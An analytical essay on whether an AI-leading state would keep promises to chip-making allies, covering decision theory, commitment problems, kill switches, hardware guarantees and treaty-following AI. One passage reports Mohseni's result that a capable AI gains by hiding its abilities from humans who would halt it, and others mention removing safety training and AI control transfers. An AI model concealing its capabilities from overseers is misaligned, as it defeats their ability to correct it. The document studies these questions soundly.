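- Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Once in town, the passenger can't cause himself to be back in the desert, so he keeps the money. The driver sees this coming and leaves him to die.
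- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. In town, the passenger already knows that he has survived, so paying would bring no further good news. He dies too.
- Logical decision theory treats a choice as the result of a decision procedure that other people may have predicted. If his procedure led him to refuse in town, the driver would have seen that in the desert. He therefore pays, and he lives.

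The driver doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the leader wants chips worth 10 to it and promises to pay k for them later, and the allies read its intentions correctly with probability a. A leader that will pay gets 10 − k with probability a. A leader that won't pay gets 10 with probability 1 − a, when the allies misread it. Being the first kind of leader is better if

a(10 − k) > 10(1 − a), or a > 10/(20 − k).

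For a payment of 1, the allies have to judge character correctly about 53% of the time, which is little better than guessing. For a payment of 7 they need 77%, and for a payment of 9 they need 91%. The allies therefore have to judge character well to rely on large promises, and the government in question might not take office for another ten years.

The leader would also pay only because its intentions affected what the allies did. If the allies would have shipped the chips anyway, perhaps because they badly needed the cash or could not tell what the leader intended, a selfish leader that reasons this way has no reason to pay them. Under this theory, it would pay partners who could have seen a breach coming and walked away, but not those who trusted it blindly.

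*How LDT helps reduce the AI arms race* applies logical decision theory (LDT) to two rival AI developers, Alice and Bob. Each would rather slow down and make its AI safe but fears that the other will race ahead. According to the post, both should slow down, and whoever wins should share the outcome with the loser. The winner could use its superintelligent AI to check whether the loser would have done the same.

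One objection, raised on the forum LessWrong, is that fair sharing isn't the only stable result. Suppose two developers, Alice and Bob, will cause everyone's death if they both race, but a developer who races alone wins 80% of the time. If Alice is racing, Bob does better to slow down and take a 20% chance of winning than to race and die. Alice might therefore race, expecting Bob to slow down, but if Bob expects the same of Alice, they both race and everyone dies.

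The other objection is that the sharing comes too late for anyone to verify it in advance. Alice can slow down now, where Bob can see, but she can only say that she intends to share. Bob's AI can check on Alice only if Bob wins, and he needs her promise in the case where he loses. When the time comes to share, Alice will know that she has won. The outcomes in which Bob might have rewarded her generosity will no longer be possible, and she will care about them only if she really follows logical decision theory. She may also have handed over to someone who doesn't follow it.

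Governments probably don't reason similarly enough for logical decision theory to matter here. A cabinet's decisions depend on elections, party deals and how tired its members are, and its rival's cabinet reaches decisions differently. If neither can predict the other well, logical and causal decision theory recommend much the same thing.

Forethought discusses a more speculative version that involves no partner. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many distant beings who make decisions in much the same way as the leader. The leader's choice to spend resources on goods they all value would then be evidence that the others will do the same, although it can't cause them to. This could persuade even a sole ruler, since it doesn't depend on how power is distributed on Earth. But the ruler would have to accept the reasoning, and the distant beings would have to value keeping a promise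 to a chip-making ally.

AI systems that advise a leader may have views on whether to keep such promises, and training can change those views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an early experiment on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model. Some forms of training with several AI agents made the model more sympathetic, even in abstract discussion, to causal decision theory, under which the passenger keeps the money.

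### Conscience, and how a partner could recognise it

Yudkowsky adds in a note that most readers would simply pay because they are honest. An honest passenger doesn't need a special decision theory, only a driver who can tell that he is honest. Honesty is also the reason most likely to last after a partner loses power, because someone who thinks promises should be kept doesn't need to ask what the other side could do if they broke one. Such people exist, since a minority of players in the experiments described earlier cooperated even in a round that everyone knew was the last.

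An AI leader's partners can't easily tell whether it would keep its promises once it no longer needed them. A leader that plans to cheat will profess the same principles as an honest one. Years of prompt payment don't distinguish the two either, if the leader needed its partners throughout.

How the leader treats people who already have no power over it is much better evidence. Suppose the leader owes money to a small country whose only useful mine has run out. An honest leader would pay, but a calculating one might also pay if others are watching and it wants to impress them. Say the allies put the chance that the leader is honest at 30%, and think a calculating leader would pay in public half the time. Seeing the payment raises their estimate to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. If they instead learn years later that the leader paid in secret, which a calculating leader would do only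 5% of the time, their estimate rises to about 90%.

Repaying a small debt to a helpless country is still weak evidence that the debtor would repay a very large one. The allies would learn more if the leader had once refused a large gain that would have come at a helpless party's expense, but such cases are rare and a leader has good reason to exaggerate them.

An ally would have some reason to trust officials if minutes of their private discussions showed that they had considered cheating a weak partner, agreed that they would get away with it, and refused because it was wrong. Lie detectors of the kind Parfit imagined would provide similar evidence, if they worked on people who had prepared for them. But both would reveal only what today's officials intend, and their intentions could change once they become far more powerful.

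The promise may also outlive everyone who made it. A ruler's conscience no longer protects the promise once the ruler dies or loses office. A belief that the country should pay its debts is harder to remove if it is common among voters, judges and civil servants. Outsiders can look for that belief in opinion polls and in how the country has treated debts left by governments it disliked. The allies might even prefer a fractious democracy where most people believe this to a very honourable autocrat. A leader could also build AI systems to honour the terms after its officials have gone, but the allies would then need some way to tell what those systems would do.

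## Why partners foresee the breach, and what that does to agreements now

Partners who can't tell whether a leader would keep its word have to plan for the possibility that it won't. If they expect the leader to stop paying once it no longer needs them, they may give it less help now, and even a leader that meant to pay could lose the deal. According to step 6 of the collapse argument, they have little reason to rely on its promise.

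### A shift in power too fast to pay for

Political scientists developed the theory behind this step to explain why states go to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war destroys things both sides value, so there is always some settlement both would prefer to fighting. They may still fail to reach it if one side is becoming stronger, because that side can't bind itself to today's terms and will demand better ones once it is stronger.

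The declining state may therefore attack while it still can. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. This can happen even when the two states understand each other's strength and motives perfectly, because a rising state that would much rather avoid war still has trouble making a believable promise.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much a rising state can credibly offer. Suppose an AI leader and a rival divide benefits worth 10 a year. With δ at 0.9, all the benefits from now on are worth 100. A war would give the winner everything but destroy a fifth of it. The leader would have a 40% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year:

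| Expected value of fighting | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.4 × 80 = 32 | 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| Rival | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 |

To keep the peace, the leader has to offer the rival at least 48. It can hand over all of this year's 10. But from next year it could get 72 by fighting, so the rival won't believe a promise that leaves it with less than that. The best credible offer is worth

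10 + 0.9 × (100 − 72) = 35.2.

The rival does better to attack, even though an enforced equal split would have given each side 50, more than either expects from war.

The bargain fails because power shifts so quickly. If the leader's chance of winning rose to 90% over five years, by 10 percentage points a year, it could credibly offer the rival about 57, because it would have several years' benefits to give away before it reached full strength. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than fighting would destroy. In the faster shift, the leader's prospects in a war rise from 32 to 64.8 (next year's 72, discounted), a gain of 32.8, while war would destroy only 20. The leader might borrow against its future wealth to pay the rival more now, but lenders would have the same reason to doubt its promise to repay.

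Fearon finds some of this reasoning in 1914. Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but not that it produced the war by itself.

Another of Fearon's cases is closer to the situation of the chip-making allies. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press them for more. A war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid. A country that sells the leader its chip-printing machines also weakens its own position in the next negotiation. But Fearon adds that this kind of problem leads to war only if even the smallest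 possible transfer changes the balance of power a great deal. An ally can ship machines a few at a time and see how the leader behaves.

The theory also doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace*. If a rival bombed the leader's data centres and both states survived, the leader could rebuild, and its promises would be no more believable than before.

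### A deal that both sides want until one of them has won

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes what such a failure could cost the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both value resources by their logarithm, as in Drexler's argument about abundance. On a base-10 scale, the race is worth

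0.5 × log 10,000 + 0.5 × log 1 = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2,

which is also the value of 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

The deal becomes less attractive as the race becomes easier to call:

| One side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the other would accept | Left over to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
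| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both countries prefer an equal split to racing as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Forethought also shows that news about who is ahead will, on average, shrink the gains from a deal. Both should therefore want to sign early, even if one is already the favourite and needs a larger share.

Suppose they agree on an equal split and the United States wins. It can now keep 10,000 units or hand over half. Keeping everything raises the value of its resources from 3.7 to 4, a gain of only 0.3. Signing the deal had improved its prospects by 1.7, but it no longer benefits from that improvement because it has already won the race. It is like a homeowner who has to pay for fire insurance at the end of the year, knowing that the house didn't burn down.

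Foreseeing this doesn't necessarily stop the two countries from signing. Suppose China would keep the deal if it won, and believes that the United States would keep it with probability h. China then gets 3.7 if it wins and an average of 3.7h if it loses, so signing is better than racing without a deal if

0.5 × 3.7 + 0.5 × 3.7h > 2, or h > 0.08.

Losing everything is so bad in this example that a one-in-ten chance of American honesty is enough to make signing worthwhile for China. But signing here doesn't lower China's chance of winning. If the agreement also required China to slow its research, and this cut its chance of winning from 50% to 40%, h would have to be above 23%. Distrust may therefore discourage governments from slowing down more than it discourages them from signing, and two governments could sign a sharing agreement in good faith and go on racing as fast as before.

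### Stopping a change that could have helped everyone

Mohseni shows that the lack of a promise can do harm even if nobody fights. In Proposition 5, humans and an AI system first reach an agreement. Humans can then keep that agreement in place by halting the move to more capable and independent AI. If they let it go ahead, they have to bargain again with an AI that may need them less and be able to hurt them more. They halt whenever the new agreement would give them less than the old one.

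Suppose the old agreement gives humans a payoff of 0.7 and the AI an output of 100. The new AI could produce 1,000, but it would leave humans only the 5% needed to keep them working. If AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, that share is worth 0.39 to them, so they halt the change. If the AI could commit to giving them 20%, they would get 0.86 and the AI would keep 800. Mohseni proves that if the AI can make such a binding promise, humans never halt a change that could leave both sides better off.

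Good treatment now can make a halt more likely, because it gives humans more to protect. In an example Mohseni computed, an AI that cared moderately about humans faced unnecessary halts in more cases than one that didn't care at all. The unnecessary halts disappeared only when the AI cared almost as much as possible. Likewise, allies that a leader pays generously today might be more reluctant to help it build whatever comes next.

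The side that can halt the other also needs to know when to do so. Under Mohseni's Proposition 6, a highly capable AI has reason to hide its abilities if humans would halt it on discovering them. If being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI and tests catch 30% of attempts to hide, it will hide as long as the effort lowers its payoff by less than 70. The result assumes that highly capable AI systems are uncommon enough for humans to let apparently weak ones continue. An AI that cares about humans hides as readily as one that doesn't. By the same logic, allies who threatened to cut off a leader on the verge of self-sufficiency would give it a reason to conceal how close it was. Discovering the concealment wouldn't show that the leader meant to cheat them.

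### What partners can do about it

The simplest response is to demand payment early. An ally that sells chips for cash doesn't have to trust the leader, but it gives up most of the later gains it hoped for. Forethought makes a similar point about private deals, arguing that if AI brings an enormous windfall, anything people can set aside from today's wealth will be small by comparison. For example, a leader that earns 10 now and will earn 1,000 later can't pay an ally the equivalent of 10% of its later income today.

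Allies can also withhold chips or machines until they get better terms. This works best early, while the leader has no other suppliers, but that is also when the threat to the allies' future seems most remote and lost sales hurt them most. The sanctioners' dilemma applies too.

An ally that hedges by dealing with two rivals is more likely to have a promise from the winner. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win, and each would have a 20% chance of keeping its promise to the ally if it won. With a promise from only one of them, the ally has a 10% chance of seeing it kept by the winner. With promises from both, the chance is 20%. Selling to both may also keep the race close, so that each country needs the ally for longer. But if hedging annoys both countries enough to halve their chances of keeping their promises, the ally's chance falls back to 10%.

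A country might instead seek favour with the front-runner. This could set off a rush, since each new supporter makes the front-runner more likely to win and so more attractive to the next. Latecomers would get little for their help because the front-runner would hardly need it. Even early supporters would be relying on the front-runner's gratitude for their reward. If many countries joined, the front-runner could also stop needing any of them sooner.

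Powerful rivals might try to stop the leader by force or sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may have good reason to do this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory and reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a country which develops superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and could then ignore every treaty it had signed.

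Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to end an AI programme, and it is hard to imagine either of the two leading AI countries, both nuclear-armed, going to war over something that looks as harmless as a data centre. But the United States ran a serious risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again, especially if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

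A threat to attack may also fail as a deterrent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that a country that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could then prevent the attack. Rivals would have to act before that moment without knowing when it would come, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Repeated dealings might not make rivals' relations more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, mutual cooperation would bring the most growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play made the instability worse, as did AI-designed "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Fearon explains why repetition can fail with the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like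 to shoot the other in the back. The one who trusts wrongly is killed, so he can't retaliate in the next round. However, Root finds that shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

Chip-making allies are unlikely to attack American data centres over unpaid revenue. They would probably respond more mildly, by taking more cash, selling less and keeping in touch with the other side.

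### How much cooperation can survive

The case for complete distrust is strongest when everyone knows the year in which the leader will stop needing its partners. In practice nobody does. Suppose that each year there is some fixed chance that the leader won't need them from the next year on, and that it has to pay before it finds out. Its δ is then its patience multiplied by the chance that it will still need them. With patience at 0.95 and dependence (b − w) at 8, the limits are:

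| Yearly chance that the need ends | Average wait | δ | Largest enforceable yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.90 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 5 years | 0.76 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 2 years | 0.48 | 3.8 |

If everyone knew when the leader would stop needing its partners, the limit on these payments would in theory be 0 in every year, although in laboratory experiments cooperation between experienced players took a long time to unravel even partly. An uncertain date can therefore keep a yearly bargain going almost until the end, but it doesn't protect a share of AI revenue that is due after that date.

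Doubt about the lead itself makes it easier to keep a rival from attacking. Return to the leader whose chance of winning a war might jump to 90% next year, and suppose there is a probability r that it does. Otherwise it stays at 40% for good, and the rival can then count on as much as 100 − 32 = 68. The leader's best credible offer this year becomes

10 + 0.9 × [28r + 68(1 − r)] = 71.2 − 36r.

That is enough to match the 48 from fighting unless r is above about 0.64. Patell and Guest list three claims that an adversary of the United States may doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is only 34%.

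Fearon thinks the first is unlikely. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a country with AGI would struggle to escape the threat of nuclear attack, since a weaker state could deliver weapons by many routes, including smuggling them into cities. Getting AGI first would therefore not justify panic or a preventive strike. This should reassure a nuclear-armed rival worried about conquest. It helps the Netherlands and South Korea much less, because they have no nuclear weapons of their own and because even a country that had them would not use them to collect a debt.

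A lead may also turn out to be temporary. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could soon erase any advantage, and a leader that expects to need its partners again has some reason to keep paying them in the meantime. If it will need them again in n years, and they would never forgive a breach, the largest payment it will keep making is

k ≤ δⁿ(b − w).

When n is 1, this formula matches the one for a leader that never stops needing its partners, except that it leaves out the term for retaliation. With dependence at 8 and δ at 0.9, the limit is 4.7 if the need returns in 5 years, 2.8 if it returns in 10, and 0.3 if it returns in 30. A more patient leader, with δ at 0.99, would give up as much as 5.9 a year throughout a 30-year lead.

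The leader's need for help until the end can also slow the unravelling, even when everyone knows the date. In the last year, its allies won't sell on credit, but they may sell for cash. If the leader pays 3 for chips that are worth 8 to it, it gains 5, and to avoid losing that gain it will honour a debt of up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 the year before. This works only if the allies are willing to refuse cash from a leader that has cheated them, or at least to insist that it settle its old debts first.

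The allies' leverage might even grow as the leader approaches self-sufficiency. Suppose that success will bring the leader 100 a year, and that losing its allies' help would delay it by a year. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.9, avoiding the delay is worth 35 to the leader if success is ten years away, 59 if it is five years away, and 90 if it is one year away. Once the leader has succeeded, the allies' help is worth nothing to it. The allies would therefore have the most leverage shortly before that point, but a leader that still earns only 10 a year can't hand over 90. It would have to promise the rest for later, when it would no longer need to keep the promise.

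## Ways to keep a breach from paying

An AI leader's allies may have the most leverage shortly before it becomes self-sufficient, so they need to use it to secure an arrangement under which the leader is still better off keeping its promise afterwards. To satisfy the enforcement formula, k ≤ δ(b − w + c), they can make each payment (k) smaller, keep the relationship going so that δ stays high, or preserve their ability to hurt the leader (c). They could also try to remove the leader's choice, for example by having AI systems make the payments.

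### Growing in step

The United States and China would both gain from agreeing early to split the future equally, but whichever country won would have little reason to hand over half. Forethought suggests that the two could try to prevent either from winning by growing in proportion, keeping roughly the balance of power they had when they signed. Each would then have to keep a long series of small promises instead of one large promise about the distant future. If one of them grew too fast or grabbed extra resources, the other would retaliate while it still could.

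Forethought gives three conditions for this to work:

1. Each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough.
2. Growth is balanced, so that no single breach can be decisive.
3. Both sides are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

The first two are closely linked, because both depend on how far a cheat can get before anyone notices. Suppose both countries' AI capabilities double every year under the agreement, a cheat can quadruple its own each year, and a three-to-one lead would be decisive. The cheat's lead then doubles each year, so the other side has about 19 months to discover the breach and respond. If AI makes everything happen ten times faster, the other side has about eight weeks.

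The United States and the Soviet Union had some success with agreements of this kind. They used satellites and inspections to check each other's nuclear arsenals. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, so each country stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles and had less reason to cheat. Forethought thinks AI rivals might similarly agree to let each side keep a way to disable the other's AI. But the treaty let either side withdraw with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002.

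A leader could also break away without giving notice. Forethought worries that a country might secretly build up the technologies it needed to do so. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss capping things that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, but point out that algorithms would keep improving under such a cap. A country with more computing power overall could spend it on AI research and pull ahead without breaking the rule.

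Balanced growth works better between two rivals of similar strength than between the leader and its chip-making allies. A country a thirtieth of the leader's size could stay at that proportion for a century and still be unable to punish a breach. It would need some other source of leverage, or enough allies to punish a breach together.

### Paying in instalments

Allies that can't keep pace with the leader can at least keep its debt to them small. The leader in the earlier example gains 8 a year from its allies beyond its outside option and has a 20% chance each year of ceasing to need them, which gave it a δ of 0.76. It agrees to pay them 30 in total for five years of chips.

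If the whole 30 is due at the end of the fifth year, the leader won't pay. Even if the allies promised to ask for nothing more and to go on helping for as long as it needed them, their future help would be worth only

0.76 × 8/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 25.3.

If the leader instead owes 6 at the end of each year, every payment is just within the yearly limit of 6.1, so it pays until it stops needing the allies. The chance that it makes all five payments is only 41%, but on average the allies receive about 20 of the 30, compared with nothing under a single payment at the end. They also never have more than one year's chips unpaid.

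Instalments need very little verification, since the allies know whether the money has arrived. But the leader can prepare for a breach by stockpiling chips while it is still paying. A stockpile raises w, so the allies should watch for chip orders much larger than the leader's data centres need.

The more serious limitation is that the leader can't pay instalments from wealth it doesn't yet have, so they protect the allies' payment for this year's chips but not a share of much later gains. Giving the allies technology instead of money might help. Aarne and Petrie describe a way to share an AI model so that other states could run it privately on their own secured chips and the developer couldn't take it back. An ally would keep every model it had received before a breach, although an old model might soon be worth little if the leader's next one were much better.

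Allies could also take ownership stakes in the leading AI companies, or ask the leader to write its promise into its constitution. These remedies don't depend on reputation, but they do depend on the leader continuing to respect property and law.

Forethought also considers negotiating the agreement in stages. A first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years and commit the parties to negotiating the rest towards the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

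A deal that expires and has to be renegotiated would be a poor way to protect an AI leader's partners, because the new terms would reflect the balance of power at that time. A leader that needed its partners much less by then could offer them far less without breaking any promise. Both sides would also know the expiry date, so they might race to be in the strongest position when it came, and the first deal could break down early. The partners could insist that the old terms stay in force until everyone agrees on new ones, but this would protect them only if the leader kept that promise too.

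### Switches on the leader's data centres

Allies that the leader no longer needs can still enforce a promise if they are able to hurt it. In its newsletter on middle powers, Forethought suggests that these countries eventually demand kill switches on American data centres. They would keep supplying chips in return for access to the best American AI. If the United States cut them off once it had superintelligence, they could destroy the data centres. So far only the United States has had anything like a switch. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had used it to keep allies from the most powerful models.

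How much a switch can enforce depends on whether it keeps up with the leader's growth. Suppose the leader has promised its allies 5% of its income, δ is 0.9, and losing a tenth of its data centres would cost it a tenth of its income for good:

| Leader's yearly income | What the switch covers | Yearly loss if allies use it (c) | Largest enforceable payment | Payment promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
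| 1,000 | A tenth of the data centres | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| 10,000 | Only the same old data centres | 100 | 90 | 500 |
| 10,000 | A tenth of all data centres, old and new | 1,000 | 900 | 500 |

In the middle row the switch still works perfectly, but the leader has built new data centres that it doesn't cover. To prevent this, the allies would have to insist on a switch in every new data centre. The switch also deters a breach only if the leader can't repair the damage quickly. If the leader could replace the lost data centres within a year, it would lose the 100 only once, and the limit in the first row would fall from 90 to 9.

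A gentler version, better suited to an unpaid bill, uses what Aarne and Petrie call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These are security processors, sealed in with AI chips, that can report what the chips have done or stop them from breaking agreed rules. The chips could require an operating licence, and each group of countries could disable much of the other's computing power by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect countries to use this veto regularly. It is meant to give those that have fallen behind some bargaining power.

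AI could also make a threat to use the switch more believable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that advanced AI might let a country commit irrevocably to retaliating, even if doing so would hurt the country itself. Forethought compares this with Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if the country's leaders were killed, but expects that AI could answer a small breach with a small response. For instance, if the leader paid a tenth less than it owed, the allies' system might switch off a few chips. An ally would then not have to worry that its own government would back down, or wait for another ally to act first.

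The allies would have to verify that the switches worked and that every data centre had one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in a thousand. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of catching at least one chip from a doctored batch of 1,000, but only about a 1% chance with a batch of ten. A handful of doctored chips couldn't run an economy, but a single one might be able to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

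A country that can make its own chips can gradually leave the scheme by building new ones without the security processor. The other countries would have time to react, and no country can yet make the most advanced chips by itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries might keep the supply chain divided on purpose. But a leader that had become self-sufficient would no longer face that obstacle. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* predicts that deterrence by sabotage will be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving, and some rivals may be unable to do enough damage to a project that worries them.

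The leader also has a legitimate reason to refuse a kill switch, because the allies could use it to extort more than they were owed. In the first row of the table, the leader has promised 50 but would pay up to 90 to keep its data centres running. The allies would therefore have to bind themselves too, perhaps by requiring several of them to agree before anyone could use the switch. That would protect the leader from one greedy ally, but also give the leader an incentive to buy off whichever ally would accept the least.

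Patell and Guest discuss another way a country could expose itself to punishment: leaving something valuable with someone else. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the United States could use the chips in the meantime, it could leave them there indefinitely. A deposit of money works less well, because a leader could wait until it got the money back and then break its promise.

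The deposit has to be large enough to matter to a far richer leader. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. A very strong leader might also take its property back by force. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips at the first sign of a breach, so that the leader would have to attack the host and cheat its partner at the same time. But this is much better suited to stopping an invasion, which is easy to detect, than to collecting a late payment.

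### AI systems that carry out the promise

To make its promise believable, a government might try to make it impossible to break. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that follow a state's instructions except where these would break a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant treaty terms, interpret them, and refuse if the risk of a breach was too high. Maas and Olasunkanmi think such agents could make a promise to share AI's benefits nearly irrevocable.

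But refusing to break a promise isn't always enough to keep it. AI agents can prevent an invasion by refusing to help plan it, if nobody else is able to. If they refuse to cancel a payment to the allies, though, an official might cancel it by hand. To secure the payment, the agents would need control of the money. They might run the tax system, for instance, and send the allies their share before the government received the rest.

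The government could still switch the systems off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that if a commitment device works by changing an AI agent so that it will take some action, the user can shut the agent down. Officials would hesitate only if they depended on the systems for other things, or if switching them off triggered a penalty.

Forethought suggests that each party build the penalty into the device by putting the terms of the deal into AI systems that could damage that party enough to make a breach unattractive. The leader would raise its own c in the formula, and no ally would need the courage to punish it. Patell and Guest consider a similar mechanism that would destroy or lock important American assets if it detected a first strike by the United States. A partner might find it very hard to confirm that such a system did what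 the leader claimed.

Patell and Guest explain what a partner would need to know about AI systems that were supposed to refuse to help threaten other countries' survival:

- The systems it knows about really would refuse, even if a skilled operator tried to trick them. Developers can't yet build AI systems that reliably do this.
- The leader has no other powerful systems. To check this, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the country.
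- Nobody has retrained the systems since the last inspection. Anyone with a copy of a model can remove some kinds of safety training cheaply.
- The systems won't help to build successors that lack the same restriction.
- They won't invent technologies that people could use against other countries without the AI's help.

The last of these could make the restriction rule out a lot of useful work, because many useful inventions also have military uses. An AI system that avoided every such invention might be little help with science.

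Mohseni adds a reason the restriction might weaken even if it worked at first. When AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than others, aligned systems last only as long as someone reliably sanctions the misaligned ones. Similarly, a government department whose AI agents ignored a burdensome treaty might get more done than one whose agents obeyed it, and other departments might copy it. Someone would have to keep finding and removing the disobedient agents, and the leader would have less and less reason to do this itself.

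Forethought's newsletter recommends this approach but also makes the strongest case against relying on it. It proposes that American superintelligence should refuse to crush other countries. The United States would give up little that it wanted, since it could still become as rich as it liked, and in return other countries would cooperate and leave its data centres alone. But the promise would be binding only if the United States had no way to break it, whether by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws, or sending the army to destroy the computers.

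That would require permanently transferring military and political power to AI, which Forethought expects many Americans would find insane. Inspecting the AI's training wouldn't be enough to verify the transfer, because the allies would also have to judge "who would win this civil war" if people and other AI systems tried to overrule the AI. Forethought thinks it would be more realistic to hand over control gradually, with no clear moment at which people could no longer take it back.

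The transfer could also go badly wrong. Patell and Guest point out that the ability to change an AI system's goals is an important protection against accidents, and that whoever can lock in respect for other countries can also lock in something much worse. The chip-making allies would be asking the leader to accept these risks for their sake, and would share many of them. Such risks are hard to justify for a share of revenue. They are easier to justify for countries that otherwise expect to be conquered, but even then the AI might protect their independence without ever paying them anything. Forethought does suggest a version in which the AI would also guarantee other countries equal access to the best AI, which would be closer to a share of the gains.

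### An enforcer that both sides build

The leader's partners could help build the AI systems they rely on, instead of trusting ones the leader built. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to the terms of the countries' agreement. The force would be strong enough to deter either country from breaking that agreement. Nobody has created such a force with people in charge, because a force strong enough to control great powers would also be worth capturing. Forethought thinks AI systems might in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, since both countries would have designed them.

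A joint enforcer would give the two countries something closer to a court with its own police, but it would have to grow as they did. If it began with 60% of the leader's strength and stayed the same size while the leader grew tenfold, it would be left with 6%. The agreement would have to give it a share of new computing power and weapons, and the enforcer would have to respond to the first missed delivery, while it was still strong enough. The leader could also look for a hidden flaw in the enforcer, or build a rival force where inspectors wouldn't find it.

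Aarne and Petrie describe a less dramatic form of joint control. The security processors on AI chips would enforce a set of rules and accept changes only if all or most of the participating countries had signed them, so no single country could rewrite the rules. The main danger is that one country might find a way around the processors and then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw, which could leave that country as the only one free of the rules.

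The two sides might also merge some of their functions until neither could easily manage alone. Forethought gives the example of the European Union, whose members gradually combined their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Forethought also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop the most advanced AI together. In the formula, merging keeps w below b, because a country that left would lose capabilities it no longer had at home. But a leader with very capable AI might be able to rebuild those capabilities quickly.

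Merging can also leave one side in control. Mohseni gives the example of mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells. They have survived for a very long time, but most of their genes moved to the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control. If the joint AI project's data centres, engineers and guards were all in the United States, the United States might similarly control the project, even if its partners remained part of it.

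In the forum discussion *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes? (2026)*, the commenter OscarD proposes that the United States and China build a single superintelligence. Each country would have some influence over its decisions, and the system could enforce their agreement. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replies that if the two countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus that they could do it safely. The exchange points to a general problem with joint enforcers. Two countries want one because they don't trust each other, but they need a great deal of trust to build it.

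Forethought says it is fairly unsure that any of this would make a high-stakes sharing agreement possible, but more hopeful than not. It expects that countries could combine several methods, but recognises that the officials who would have to approve the most promising ones might find them too strange or untested.

### Why the allies should ask early

A leader will accept a device that binds it only if it gains more from the deal than it expects to lose from the device. Suppose its allies' cooperation is worth 8 a year to it and the discount factor δ is 0.9. That cooperation is then worth 80 in total, counting this year. If the allies refused to supply the leader without a kill switch, it would accept one from which it expected to lose 40. If the yearly value of their cooperation falls to 1, the total falls to 10, and the leader would reject the same switch.

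A leader may also change the kind of promise it offers. Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees that preserve the balance of power from guarantees that only protect other countries' sovereignty. Leading countries would much prefer to give the second kind, which would let them keep their advantage. A country that accepted such a guarantee might be far behind by the time an unforeseen technology threatened it, and would then have less to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore think countries that are behind may prefer to push for a balance of power while they still have military and economic leverage.

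The allies may lose their leverage before the technology is ready. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible hardware guarantees could take several years to develop, and nobody yet knows how to build an AI system that would keep a promise against its owner's wishes. Until the technology exists, the allies could only get the leader to promise it for later, and the leader might break that promise too.

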